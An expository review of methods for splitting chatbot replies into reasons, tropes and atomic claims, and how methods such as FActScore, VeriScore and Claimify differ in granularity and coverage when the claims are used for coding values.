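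For each proposition, the researchers separated the replies that agreed from those that disagreed and split both sets into sentences. A program converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A clustering program then grouped the sentences whose embeddings were close together. The researchers discarded sentences that fitted no group, groups with fewer than ten sentences, and groups with more than half the sentences on their side. They chose the most central sentence in each remaining group to represent it. Finally, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove groups whose representative sentence contained no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition".

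This left 584 tropes. One of them, that a just society ensures equal opportunities for all, appeared in several models' replies in many wordings. A reply counts as using a trope if any of its sentences belongs to that trope's group.

A trope records why a reply takes its position, which a stance alone leaves out. Two chatbots might both advise against taking a father's car keys, one because the decision is his and the other because he would otherwise have to walk along a busy road. They take the same stance, but the first reason supports autonomy and the second supports safety.

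Wright and colleagues also found that models told to answer as people with different politics sometimes gave the same reasons, even though their multiple-choice answers often diverged sharply. In the open-ended replies about social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right personas alike. One was the argument that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits. The researchers had grouped agreeing and disagreeing replies separately, so replies that shared a trope had also taken the same side of the proposition. The overlap therefore shows that different personas sometimes reached the same position for the same reason when they could answer freely, but not that models used one reason to defend opposite positions.

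The filters on group size removed 95% of about 570,000 sentences, so they would drop a reason that a model gave only once or worded unusually. This loss is acceptable in a search for habits, but it makes tropes unsuitable for measuring the balance of values in a single reply.

The groups are also looser than their labels suggest, because their sentences don't all make the same claim. In one automated check, only 47.1% of the sentences entailed the short paraphrase of their trope, meaning that the paraphrase must be true if the sentence is. Another 52.3% neither entailed nor contradicted it. A separate model classified 92% of the sentences as favouring their trope, so most groups do seem to share a theme.

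### Keeping a reason with its conclusion

Suppose a second chatbot had answered the question about the father like this:

> Reaction time slows with age, but he can allow for that by driving in daylight and leaving more space. Don't press him to take tests.

Both chatbots mention that reaction time slows with age. In the original reply the fact is a reason for the tests, while here the chatbot raises it as an objection and answers it. A coder who saw the claim in isolation would have to give it the same code in both replies.

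An argument unit would show the difference because it includes both the fact and the advice. When reasoning is divided into steps, the fact and the final judgement may be in separate units, so the coder has to read the steps together to see how the fact bears on the judgement. Tropes connect a reason to the stance of the whole reply, so sentences about reaction time from replies in favour of tests would go into one set, and similar sentences from replies against tests would go into another.

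That sorting works best when a reply clearly takes a side. Wright and colleagues classified replies that took no side as "None" and drew no tropes from them. If the proposition were "The family should take his keys", the original reply about the father might get that label because it leaves the decision to him but asks for tests that could end his driving. The method could therefore exclude many of the replies in which two values compete.

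Argument units can include such replies, but their greater length makes them harder to code. "Start by asking him how he feels about driving" could be part of the argument for respecting his wishes or a tactful way to introduce the tests. If a coder gives the argument for the tests a single code for safety, the hint of autonomy in "ask him" is lost. Adding a code for autonomy gives that hint the same weight as the three tests.

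## How atomic claims are extracted from a text

An atomic claim is much shorter than an argument and often shorter than a sentence, so it is less likely to express two values at once. Researchers developed atomic claim extraction to check whether language models' statements are true. A model rewrites a text as a list of short statements, and a checker compares each with a trusted source. Value coding can use the same list, with a coder identifying which value each statement supports instead of checking whether it is true.

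### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of the method in *FActScore*. They asked three systems, including ChatGPT, to write biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. They used units smaller than sentences because a sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of them mixed facts supported by Wikipedia with unsupported ones.

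FActScore splits a biography into sentences, then prompts InstructGPT, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to break each sentence into independent facts. The prompt contains worked examples, each a sentence followed by its list of facts, but doesn't define a fact, so the examples largely determine how finely the model divides the text. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which rebuilds the system with open models, reports that a search program picks the examples that most resemble the sentence.

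Some of these examples divide a sentence very finely. In one, half a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes five facts, each repeating the one before it and adding a detail: he became an astronaut, he became one of the third group of astronauts, he became one of the third group selected, NASA selected them, and this happened in 1963. Another example turns a list of four football teams into eight facts, because each team appears once with the words "during his professional career" and once without. The people who revised InstructGPT's lists split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

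Fact-checkers then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. In the automated version, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a model judges whether the claim is true or false. The score for one reply is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I(a)

Here y is the reply, A is its list of claims, and |A| is the number of claims. I(a) is 1 if the source supports claim a and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the supported claims.

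One sentence in the study, which names three TV shows that Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared in, was split into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in *ASAP*, but not her appearances in the other two shows. The last two claims were only that those other programmes were TV shows, and the checkers marked them irrelevant because they depended on the unsupported claims. Irrelevant claims still count in the total, so the sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. Leaving them out would raise the score to 4/6, or 67%.

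A model's overall score is the average share of supported claims per reply, excluding replies in which it declined to answer. If 8 of 10 claims are supported in one reply and 10 of 40 in another, the model scores (0.80 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.525. Pooling all 50 claims would give 0.36, because the longer reply would count for more. Anyone measuring how often a value appears across many replies must also choose between averaging each reply's share and pooling the claims.

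Min and colleagues say their formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the facts in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies partly because these assumptions hold fairly well there, and they warn against using the score for open-ended or debatable material. Value coding has no reference source, but an unweighted share of claims that express a value still assumes that every claim matters equally. "The decision is his" would count as much as the suggestion of an eye exam. Whether a claim supports autonomy is also much easier to dispute than whether Wikipedia supports a date of birth.

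### Standalone and verifiable claims

FActScore's claims often contain words such as "he" and "the film". This causes little trouble in a biography, because FActScore checks each claim against the subject's Wikipedia page. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims with Google Search instead, and a search for "he made his acting debut" is useless without the person's name.

SAFE therefore adds two steps after extracting claims with FActScore's prompt and a short description of the task. First, a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, using the whole reply as context, a step called decontextualization. Then a model decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

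In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found several weaknesses in this design. Rewriting and filtering claims one at a time is slow and expensive. In five texts, the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, when a reply to a question about the interiors of beautiful castles discussed Castello Maniace in Sicily, SAFE discarded the claim that gave the castle's construction dates. A similar filter might discard "Reaction time slows with age", because the claim mentions neither the father nor his keys.

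The order of the steps may also matter. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports its best results from first rewriting the text with its context and then extracting claims sentence by sentence. A prompt that asks for standalone claims does not always produce them. In a hand check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found 13 that were accurate but unclear without the surrounding text.

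VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, extracts and rewrites claims in a single step. The model's input is one marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, plus the question if the text answers one. The model extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to replace pronouns and vague descriptions with names.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, whereas FActScore and SAFE try to extract everything, including opinions and figures of speech that no source could confirm. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, together with any details needed to identify it, such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim, though a finer method could split it into three. The prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions, and the model writes "No verifiable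 claim" when nothing remains. In tests, VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from creative stories. Most of the reply about the keys would be excluded under these rules because it is advice.

Both methods also changed the score, because FActScore lets a model do well by saying very little. They set a target number of claims, K, and calculate:

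- precision = supported claims / all claims
- recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = precision and recall combined as in the ordinary F1 score

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in replies to the same kind of prompt. If a reply has ten claims, eight of them supported, and K is 16, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1@K is about 0.62. A value share does not adjust for the number of claims, so a reply with two coded claims can have the same share as a reply with forty.

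### The stages of Claimify

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that extracts claims in four stages. Like VeriScore, it keeps only verifiable factual claims, but it also removes sentences whose meaning is unclear.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | When a sentence is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
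| Splitting | A question and its answer | Separate sentences, each with context | Never |
| Selection | One sentence, the question, and up to five sentences before and five after | The sentence, reduced to its verifiable content if necessary | It has no verifiable content |
| Disambiguation | The selected sentence, the question, and up to five sentences before | A sentence with one clear meaning | The context doesn't settle what it means |
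| Decomposition | The clarified sentence, the question, and up to five sentences before | A list of standalone claims | The model finds no claims |

A standard program splits the text into sentences and joins any piece of fewer than five characters to the next sentence. The context given to the model with each sentence can also include headings. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that five sentences of context may be too few for a long list. An item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be a recommendation or a report of what a company has done, and the line that settles this may be too far back to be included.

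In the selection step, the model can keep a sentence unchanged, remove the parts that nobody could verify, or label the whole sentence "No verifiable claims". In one example, it removes "mind blowing" from a description of a neutron star's speed but keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second. In another, it drops a sentence advising travellers to use public transport. The model processes each sentence three times, and the sentence moves to the next step only if the model finds something verifiable at least twice.

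In the next stage, disambiguation, the model looks for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity means a word such as "they" or "next year" has no clear referent. Structural ambiguity means the grammar allows more than one reading. For example, if a sentence says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, each company may have benefited in both areas or in only one. The model judges whether a group of readers who saw the question and the context would probably agree on one reading. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to express that reading. If they wouldn't, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Again, at least two of three outputs must succeed.

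Suppose a user asks for the history of a company called TurboCorp, and the reply states that John Smith moved into management in 2010. The next sentence is "At the time, he led the company's operations and finance teams." The model can resolve all three vague references and produce "In 2010, John Smith led TurboCorp's operations and finance teams."

The last stage, decomposition, turns that sentence into two claims, one about each team. The model usually puts square brackets around any information it adds that the question or context implies but the sentence doesn't state. For example, when the question asks about celebrities' stances on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" can become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets would let a value coder see which words the chatbot wrote and which the extractor supplied.

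The prompt for this stage also instructs the model to keep track of who said what. If a text reports that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the claim must mention John. Otherwise, a value coder might attribute John's value to the chatbot, which only reported it.

Decomposition can turn one sentence into many claims. In one of the prompt's examples, two people discuss how mentorship and networking can benefit careers, for instance through promotions and raises. Pairing each person with each topic gives four claims, and pairing each of those with each benefit gives eight more, for a total of twelve. But the model doesn't split every list. In another example, companies must spend 2% of their profits on carbon credits, renewable energy projects or reforestation. This sentence remains one claim, because splitting it could turn a choice of three options into three separate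 duties.

### Triples, questions and marked words

Claimify's claims are complete sentences that a model has freely rewritten. Other methods restrict the form of a claim, which makes its boundaries clearer or ties it more closely to the original text.

A claim can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as ("France", "located in", "Europe"). *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses triples because short sentences like FActScore's are hard to define and often overlap. However, a triple has room for only one relation, so conditions and other details have to be recorded elsewhere or are lost. In the reply about the keys, the triple ("the user", "should request", "a road test") leaves out "If he wants to continue", so the advice seems to apply even if the father doesn't want to keep driving.

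*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps such details by attaching them to the triple as qualifiers. Its example is a text saying that France is in Europe and that it has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore turns this into two claims. TriQua produces two triples and attaches two qualifiers to the second, one for the date and one for the exclusion. It counts each triple and each qualifier as one unit, so the text has four. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 50% with VeriScore's claims and 75% with TriQua's units. In the reply about the keys, "if he wants to continue" could be a qualifier, but a researcher would have to decide whether to give it its own value code.

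Predicate–argument structures divide a sentence further. A predicate is usually a verb, and its arguments are the words for who did something, to whom, when or how. Formal versions require annotators with linguistic training, so Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, write each relation as a simple question and answer. "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile" becomes seven pairs, among them "Who bought something? Mary" and "How did someone give? With a smile."

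Splitting a text into question-and-answer pairs makes it easier to find the exact error. Cattan and colleagues analysed a news summary that wrongly stated that a man had died of measles, when tests had not yet established the cause of death. FActScore's method produced five claims, and only one was supported. Seven of the 12 question-and-answer pairs were supported, because they separated the fact that the man had died from the unsupported cause.

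Question-answer pairs this small would often be useless for coding values. For example, "Who wants something? He" supports neither autonomy nor safety. The parser that writes the pairs also had no training examples for sentences such as "John is a musician", in which a form of "to be" links the subject to a description, so the researchers use a separate model for these. Without it, the method might miss "The decision is his".

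A model can also turn each piece of information into a question, answer the question from a source, and compare the two answers. When Min and colleagues tried this, many of the questions were too vague. From the fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model asked what his job was and received the answer "Vice President". Both answers were correct, but the method counted the fact as unsupported because the answers differed. For coding values, a question alone also doesn't show whether the reply recommends or opposes an action. "Should the father take a road test?" could come from either kind of reply.

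The last alternative adds no new words. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) defines a proposition as a set of words marked in the original sentence. The set must correspond to a distinct fact the reader learns from the sentence, include all the words relevant to that fact, and not simply combine other propositions. The words don't have to be next to each other, and propositions can share them. In the third sentence of the reply, "ask him to take" could therefore belong to three propositions, each ending with a different test. A coder can see exactly where each proposition came from, but still has to read "respect that" with the words around it.

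*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model lists claims but must copy them word for word. Copying reduces the risk that the model will correct a mistake while restating a claim. It could also keep the model from changing a tactful "ask him to take" into a blunter "he must take", although the copied words might be unclear when read alone.

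### Seven claims from one reply

Many current prompts are much simpler than Claimify. The one in *MaxIM* (2026) asks for complete sentences that each express a single fact or assertion. The model must replace pronouns with nouns and leave out no factual information. The prompt supplies only the passage, and the reply about the keys never says who "he" is or what the decision concerns, so a researcher would have to add the user's question. The instructions would also need to make clear that advice counts, because a model could take "factual information" to exclude it. With those two changes, a reasonable result is:

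| Claim | Original sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decision about driving belongs to the father. | 1 | Autonomy |
| 2. The user should start by asking the father how he feels about driving. | 2 | Autonomy |
| 3. If the father wants to continue driving, the user should respect that. | 3 | Autonomy |
| 4. If the father wants to continue driving, the user should ask him to take a road test. | 3 | Safety |
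| 5. If the father wants to continue driving, the user should ask him to take an eye exam. | 3 | Safety |
| 6. If the father wants to continue driving, the user should ask him to take a medication review. | 3 | Safety |
| 7. Reaction time slows with age. | 4 | Safety |

Three claims support autonomy and four concern safety. Four of the seven came from the third sentence. The claims leave out the word "but", which contrasted the tests with the father's wishes, and the condition that the reply stated once appears four times.

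The same text could be split into more or fewer than seven claims. A model that followed FActScore's examples closely might add "The father should take tests" or "A road test is a test". Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no clear place to stop looking for smaller claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but it also implies that at least one state has such a ban, and even that California exists. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets one limit by ruling out claims that nearly repeat each other.

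Another reasonable prompt would produce fewer claims. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) asks for facts that are "granular but not oversegmented". If the same subject and predicate apply to several objects, the model must list the objects together. Claims 4 to 6 would then become one:

> If the father wants to continue driving, the user should ask him to take a road test, an eye exam and a medication review.

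The meaning of the reply would be the same, but the list would now have three claims for autonomy and two for safety.

The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instead calls for splitting items joined by a word such as "and" if they could receive different labels when checked against the source. This rule would separate the three tests, since a source might support the eye exam but contain nothing about the medication review. If a researcher adapted the rule for value coding, however, the labels would be values, and all three tests would probably receive the label "safety". The rule would then leave them together as one claim.

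## How far extraction methods differ in granularity and completeness

One reasonable prompt split the reply about the keys into seven claims and another into five. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how large such differences become when only the method changes.

### Six methods on the same biographies

They took the biographies that Min and colleagues released with FActScore, 500 from each of 12 language models, and extracted claims from all 6,000 in six ways. Three were existing prompts: FActScore's own, one from WiCE (a dataset for checking sentences from Wikipedia), and one by Chen and colleagues with the instruction to split each sentence "as much as possible". A fourth prompt included a grammatical analysis of each sentence. In the fifth method, a rule-based program called PredPatt picked out predicates and their arguments, and a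 model turned the fragments into readable sentences. The sixth was a new prompt based on ideas from philosophy and linguistics.

Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to compare the methods. A model checks each claim against the sentence it came from, and the score is the average number of supported claims per biography.

| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Claims supported by their sentence | FActScore |
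|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| New prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The new prompt produced more than twice as many supported claims as the WiCE prompt from the same text. It draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that an atomic fact either gives a thing a property or relates one thing to another. Wanner and colleagues combined this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that treats an event as a thing in its own right and breaks a sentence into statements about it. "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" then means roughly:

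There was a birth. The person born was Song Kang-ho, the place was Gongju, and the year was 1967.

A sentence can be divided at each "and". Wanner and colleagues divided a sentence about a man's birth into five claims: he was born, the birth occurred in Gongju, it occurred in South Korea, it occurred in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea. They divided all 21 of FActScore's example sentences by hand the same way, and the new prompt includes a selection of these as examples for the model.

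The examples in a prompt mattered more than the instruction. Chen and colleagues' prompt and FActScore's have different instructions, but this study used the same examples in both, and their DecompScores were 32.1 and 31.7. For a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, the two prompts produced identical lists of claims. The new prompt's instruction is also much like FActScore's, so its higher score probably comes from the new examples. The number of examples made little difference, as cutting FActScore's seven fixed examples to one added an average of only 1.3 claims per biography. A researcher who carefully defines a claim for value coding but borrows examples from a factuality prompt may therefore get that prompt's granularity.

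An extraction method can produce a longer list of claims by repeating information rather than dividing it more finely. The sentence about Nash mentions his early talent and the two degrees he earned from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. FActScore's prompt and the new prompt each produced nine claims from it, but FActScore's claims repeat earlier ones and add a detail each time. An error about where Nash studied would make three of FActScore's claims wrong and one of the new prompt's, while an error about the year would make one of FActScore's claims wrong and three of the new prompt's. DecompScore counts every supported claim, including repetitions.

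It can also reward a list that leaves something out. Another sentence describes Alfred Hitchcock's death and his "rich legacy" of films. Wanner and colleagues found 15 claims in it by hand. The new prompt produced eight and dropped the word "rich", as did FActScore's prompt. The WiCE prompt produced only five but kept the word. In value coding, an evaluative adjective like "rich" might be the only sign of a value in a sentence.

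### The effect on FActScore

The average FActScore, which is meant to measure how accurate a biography is, ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on how the claims were extracted. Most of that spread comes from PredPatt, which produced odd claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The five prompts all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The WiCE prompt and the new prompt both scored 33.0%, although one produced twice as many claims as the other. The percentage can stay the same when the number of claims doubles if the method splits supported and unsupported content about equally finely.

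The extraction method can also change which model scores higher. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with all five prompts, but lower with PredPatt (35.6% versus 36.8%).

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that its source sentence doesn't support, so that the writer of a biography doesn't get the blame for the extractor's mistakes. This removed an average of 0.2 claims per biography from the WiCE prompt's lists, 1.2 from the new prompt's and 4 from PredPatt's. It raised FActScore in nearly every case, but the methods' average scores still ranged from 27.6% to 38.0%. Filtering can't restore missing claims or make two methods divide a sentence equally finely.

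The same filter would suit value coding, since a coder should not attribute to a chatbot a value that the extractor introduced. But the study covers only English biographies, which contain little advice.

### Four methods on the same AI answers

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify against three other extraction methods, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on text closer to a chatbot's advice. They used 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot had given to questions on many topics, divided into 6,490 sentences. Every method received the same sentences and used the same model, GPT-4o. DnD, by Wanner and two co-authors, extracts and rewrites claims in a single prompt.

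| Method | Claims | Sentences that produced claims | Claims per such sentence | Claims entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 40.4% | 2.85 | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 58.3% | 3.31 | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 98.7% | 3.78 | 96.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 96.5% | 4.64 | 89.1% |

The totals leave out duplicates and unusable statements, such as sentence fragments and the introductions to lists. (The two middle columns leave out only the duplicates.)

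DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, mostly because it extracted claims from more sentences. It used 2.4 times as many sentences and took about 1.6 times as many claims from each. VeriScore and Claimify skip sentences without verifiable facts, whereas SAFE and DnD have no instructions for such sentences and extract claims from nearly every sentence.

The last column shows how many claims must be true if the source text is true. For DnD, about 3,000 claims failed this test. The most common errors Metropolitansky and Larson saw were outside knowledge and invalid inferences. One answer mentioned the Curiosity rover without naming its owner, and the extractor added that it was NASA's. Another answer mentioned that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower, which was built for the 1889 World's Fair, and the extractor placed those critics at the fair. Errors like these could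 change a value code. If an extractor turned "ask him to take a road test" into "The father may be a dangerous driver", a coder would see an explicit concern for safety that the chatbot never stated.

GPT-4o made these judgements too. In a sample of 80 claims, it disagreed with the researchers on five.

### Missing and added content

Entailment shows whether a method adds content, but a method that extracted one safe claim from a long answer could still score 100%. To find out what was missing, Metropolitansky and Larson introduced element-level coverage. A model first breaks each sentence into separate pieces of information, called elements, and labels each one verifiable or unverifiable. It then checks whether the extracted claims cover each element, either explicitly or by implication. Two of the resulting measures are:

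- recall = verifiable elements covered / all verifiable elements
- specificity = unverifiable elements left out / all unverifiable elements

An unverifiable element counts as left out if the claims only imply it.

Their example is the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". Suppose its elements are that the flag is iconic, that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Only the last two are verifiable. A method that extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" omits both numbers and includes the opinion, so it scores zero on both measures. A method that extracts one claim about the 50 stars and another about the 13 stripes gets full marks on both. The two methods would score the same if they were judged only on whether they found a factual claim somewhere in the sentence.

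| Method | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore had the highest entailment rate of the four methods but missed almost half of the verifiable elements. SAFE produced nearly twice as many claims as Claimify but covered about the same share of the verifiable content. Its extra claims came partly from opinions, advice and other material that Claimify is designed to remove.

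These results probably overstate Claimify's performance a little. Its developers designed the measure, and they left out sentences that Claimify had dropped as ambiguous, even though it would have missed any facts in them. They also used only the 81% of sentences for which the model and the human annotators agreed about whether there was anything to verify. However, their manual check was reassuring, as they accepted the elements in 76 of 80 sentences and 97% of the coverage labels for those 76.

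Methods with high specificity may suit value coding poorly because they leave out most unverifiable content, which often expresses values most directly. The study's annotation guidelines give "Try to show appreciation to your friends" as an example of a sentence with no verifiable claim, along with opinions such as "Technological progress should be inclusive". DnD, which has low specificity, explicitly kept about 80% of the unverifiable elements. It might be a better starting point, but a researcher would have to filter out its many unsupported additions.

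More recent studies suggest that additions have become rare on factual text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports a hand check of 410 claims, which found one that misstated its source and three missing claims. *ReqGenX* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 on old software requirements documents. For most combinations of model and dataset, fewer than 3% of the extracted statements lacked support in the source. But the study warns that a low rate of unsupported statements doesn't mean extraction loses nothing, and it treats coverage of the source as a separate question.

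A model's list of claims can be faithful and still differ from the one a person would write. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* compared models' claims with human-written lists for 635 sentences. The best method, using Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 score of 81.8%. The score is based on shared words, so it penalises some harmless differences in wording as well as differences in content.

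Removing claims after extraction can also change the result. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving accuracy and scored its answers with VeriScore, which gives credit for true claims even if they are irrelevant to the question. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. The search results used as evidence, the target number of claims and the choice of judge model each changed the scores more than any of the five training methods.

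### How small a claim should be

Wanner and colleagues favour small claims because they make errors easier to locate. In their example, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" is unsupported as a single claim, but splitting it in two shows that Babbage's profession is right and his nationality wrong. They prefer the method that produces the most supported claims, especially if reading its output confirms that the claims are small and cover the text.

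Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation for two reasons. They argue that division has no clear endpoint, since even "California exists" could count as a claim, and earlier studies didn't find that finer claims consistently improved fact-checking.

Russell's theory provides a rough endpoint, because division stops at a single property or a relation between two things. Wanner and colleagues also exclude existence as a property, which rules out "California exists". But their rule still allows claims that few readers would miss if they were left out, such as "Michael Collins was born on the 31st day of a month" and "He has music". The model also did not follow the rule fully, since it found only eight of the 15 claims about Hitchcock.

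*CREDENCE* uses grammar to decide when to stop splitting claims. Its program flags a claim as too large if it contains two clauses joined by a word such as "and", each with its own subject and verb. It also flags claims containing adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "because" or "if", or relative clauses with their own subject. It ignores lists of nouns, so "Paris and Berlin" can stay together. In a sample of 200 claims, 4% of the program's flags were false alarms, compared with 19% for a simple search for words such as "and" and "but".

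This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it could distort advice. The three tests in the reply about the keys would stay together because they are a list of nouns, but the program would flag "If he wants to continue" because it is an adverbial clause. Splitting it off could lose the condition, as a triple does, and produce the claim "He wants to continue", which the chatbot never made. Asking a model to repair its own claims instead is also risky. *CREDENCE* proves that such repairs can create new oversized claims while fixing old ones, and it allows only one attempt per sentence.

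Other researchers set the granularity to suit the text. *MedSNIP* (2026), a project on checking medical answers, uses two sets of rules. In consumer health information, "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" becomes three claims. In descriptions of clinical cases, each sentence normally remains one claim, and a chain of causes stays together. A prompt can also largely fix the number of claims. The one in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) sets a target of 8 to 15 claims per response, with fewer for a shallow response and up to 20 for a rich one. Aiming for that range could make a short reply and a long one appear to contain similar amounts of advice.

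### Why the best size depends on the checker

Researchers can use fact-checking to test whether dividing a text into smaller claims leads to more correct verdicts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found that this depends partly on the verifier, the model that compares each claim with the evidence. They divided texts with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore, checked the claims, and combined the results into one verdict on the whole text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so random guessing would score about 50%.

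FActScore's prompt divided sentences from Wikipedia into an average of 3.9 claims. This slightly raised the accuracy of AlignScore, the weaker of two verifiers, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered the accuracy of MiniCheck, the stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4o mini was 65.3% accurate when the answers were not divided, 57.9% accurate with FActScore's prompt, and 67.3% accurate with VeriScore's prompt, which produced fewer claims.

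Hu, Long and Wang explain this as a trade-off. A short claim is easier to check, but each additional claim brings another chance of a bad search result or an extraction error. They express the benefit of dividing a text as:

benefit = A(small) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A(small) is the verifier's accuracy on small claims, and A(whole) is its accuracy on the whole text, both when nothing else goes wrong. E is the combined chance of extraction and search errors when the text is divided, and e is the chance of a search error when it isn't.

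Suppose, with invented figures, that E is 0.15 and e is 0.05. If division raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80, the benefit is 0.68 − 0.57 = 0.11. A strong verifier might improve only from 0.90 to 0.93, which gives 0.7905 − 0.855, a loss of about 0.06.

Whether dividing a text helps also depends on its length. Hu, Long and Wang built texts from one to nine single-sentence claims and told GPT-4o to divide each text into an exact number of parts. For one-sentence texts, the F1 score fell from 0.94 with no division to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 with no division to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

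They also looked at cases where splitting the text had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. FActScore's prompt tended to repeat information and split simple facts too far, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. For example, one passage about a Russian fighter aircraft ends with the factors that the aircraft's success will depend on. VeriScore's prompt omitted these factors, while FActScore's put them in vague claims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations". Splitting can also remove contrasts and causes, such as the "but" that was lost when the reply about the keys became seven claims.

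Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, looked for the best claim size for each verifier. They started with human-written claims that each contained one fact and merged them in pairs, making claims with two, four, eight and 16 facts. They call the logarithm of the number of facts in a claim its "atomicity", so in their study higher atomicity means larger claims. They measured each verifier's confidence, defined as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false".

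When the verifiers had retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, an older Llama 7B model about claims with two, and a small T5 model about claims with four. The T5 result means little because its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all claim sizes, far less than that of the two Llama models. Changing a verifier's instructions could also change the claim size at which its confidence was highest.

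Lu and colleagues used these preferences to train a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. For claims with two or four facts, it raised the verifier's confidence by an average of 0.07 over existing methods. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on text from Perplexity, an AI search service, but hardly changed on text from ChatGPT, so a verifier's confidence can rise without its accuracy improving. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also trains an extractor to suit its verifier. In a blind comparison of 25 responses, human judges found the extractor's claims about as complete as those from FActScore's and VeriScore's prompts.

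In value coding, the coder takes the place of the verifier in fact-checking. A strong model might identify both values in the third sentence about the keys without dividing it, while a weaker one might detect only "respect that" unless given the tests separately. This is an inference from fact-checking, where researchers can tune the size of claims against known answers. Value coders would have to tune it against human codes, which are often disputed.

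### Whether repeated runs produce the same claims

The same method can also extract different claims from the same text, because a language model's output may vary between runs. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same pieces of reasoning, which models had written while working through logic puzzles. It compared the lists using Jaccard overlap, the number of claims in both lists divided by the number of different claims in either. For example, two lists of 25 claims each that share 22 have an overlap of 22/28, or 0.79.

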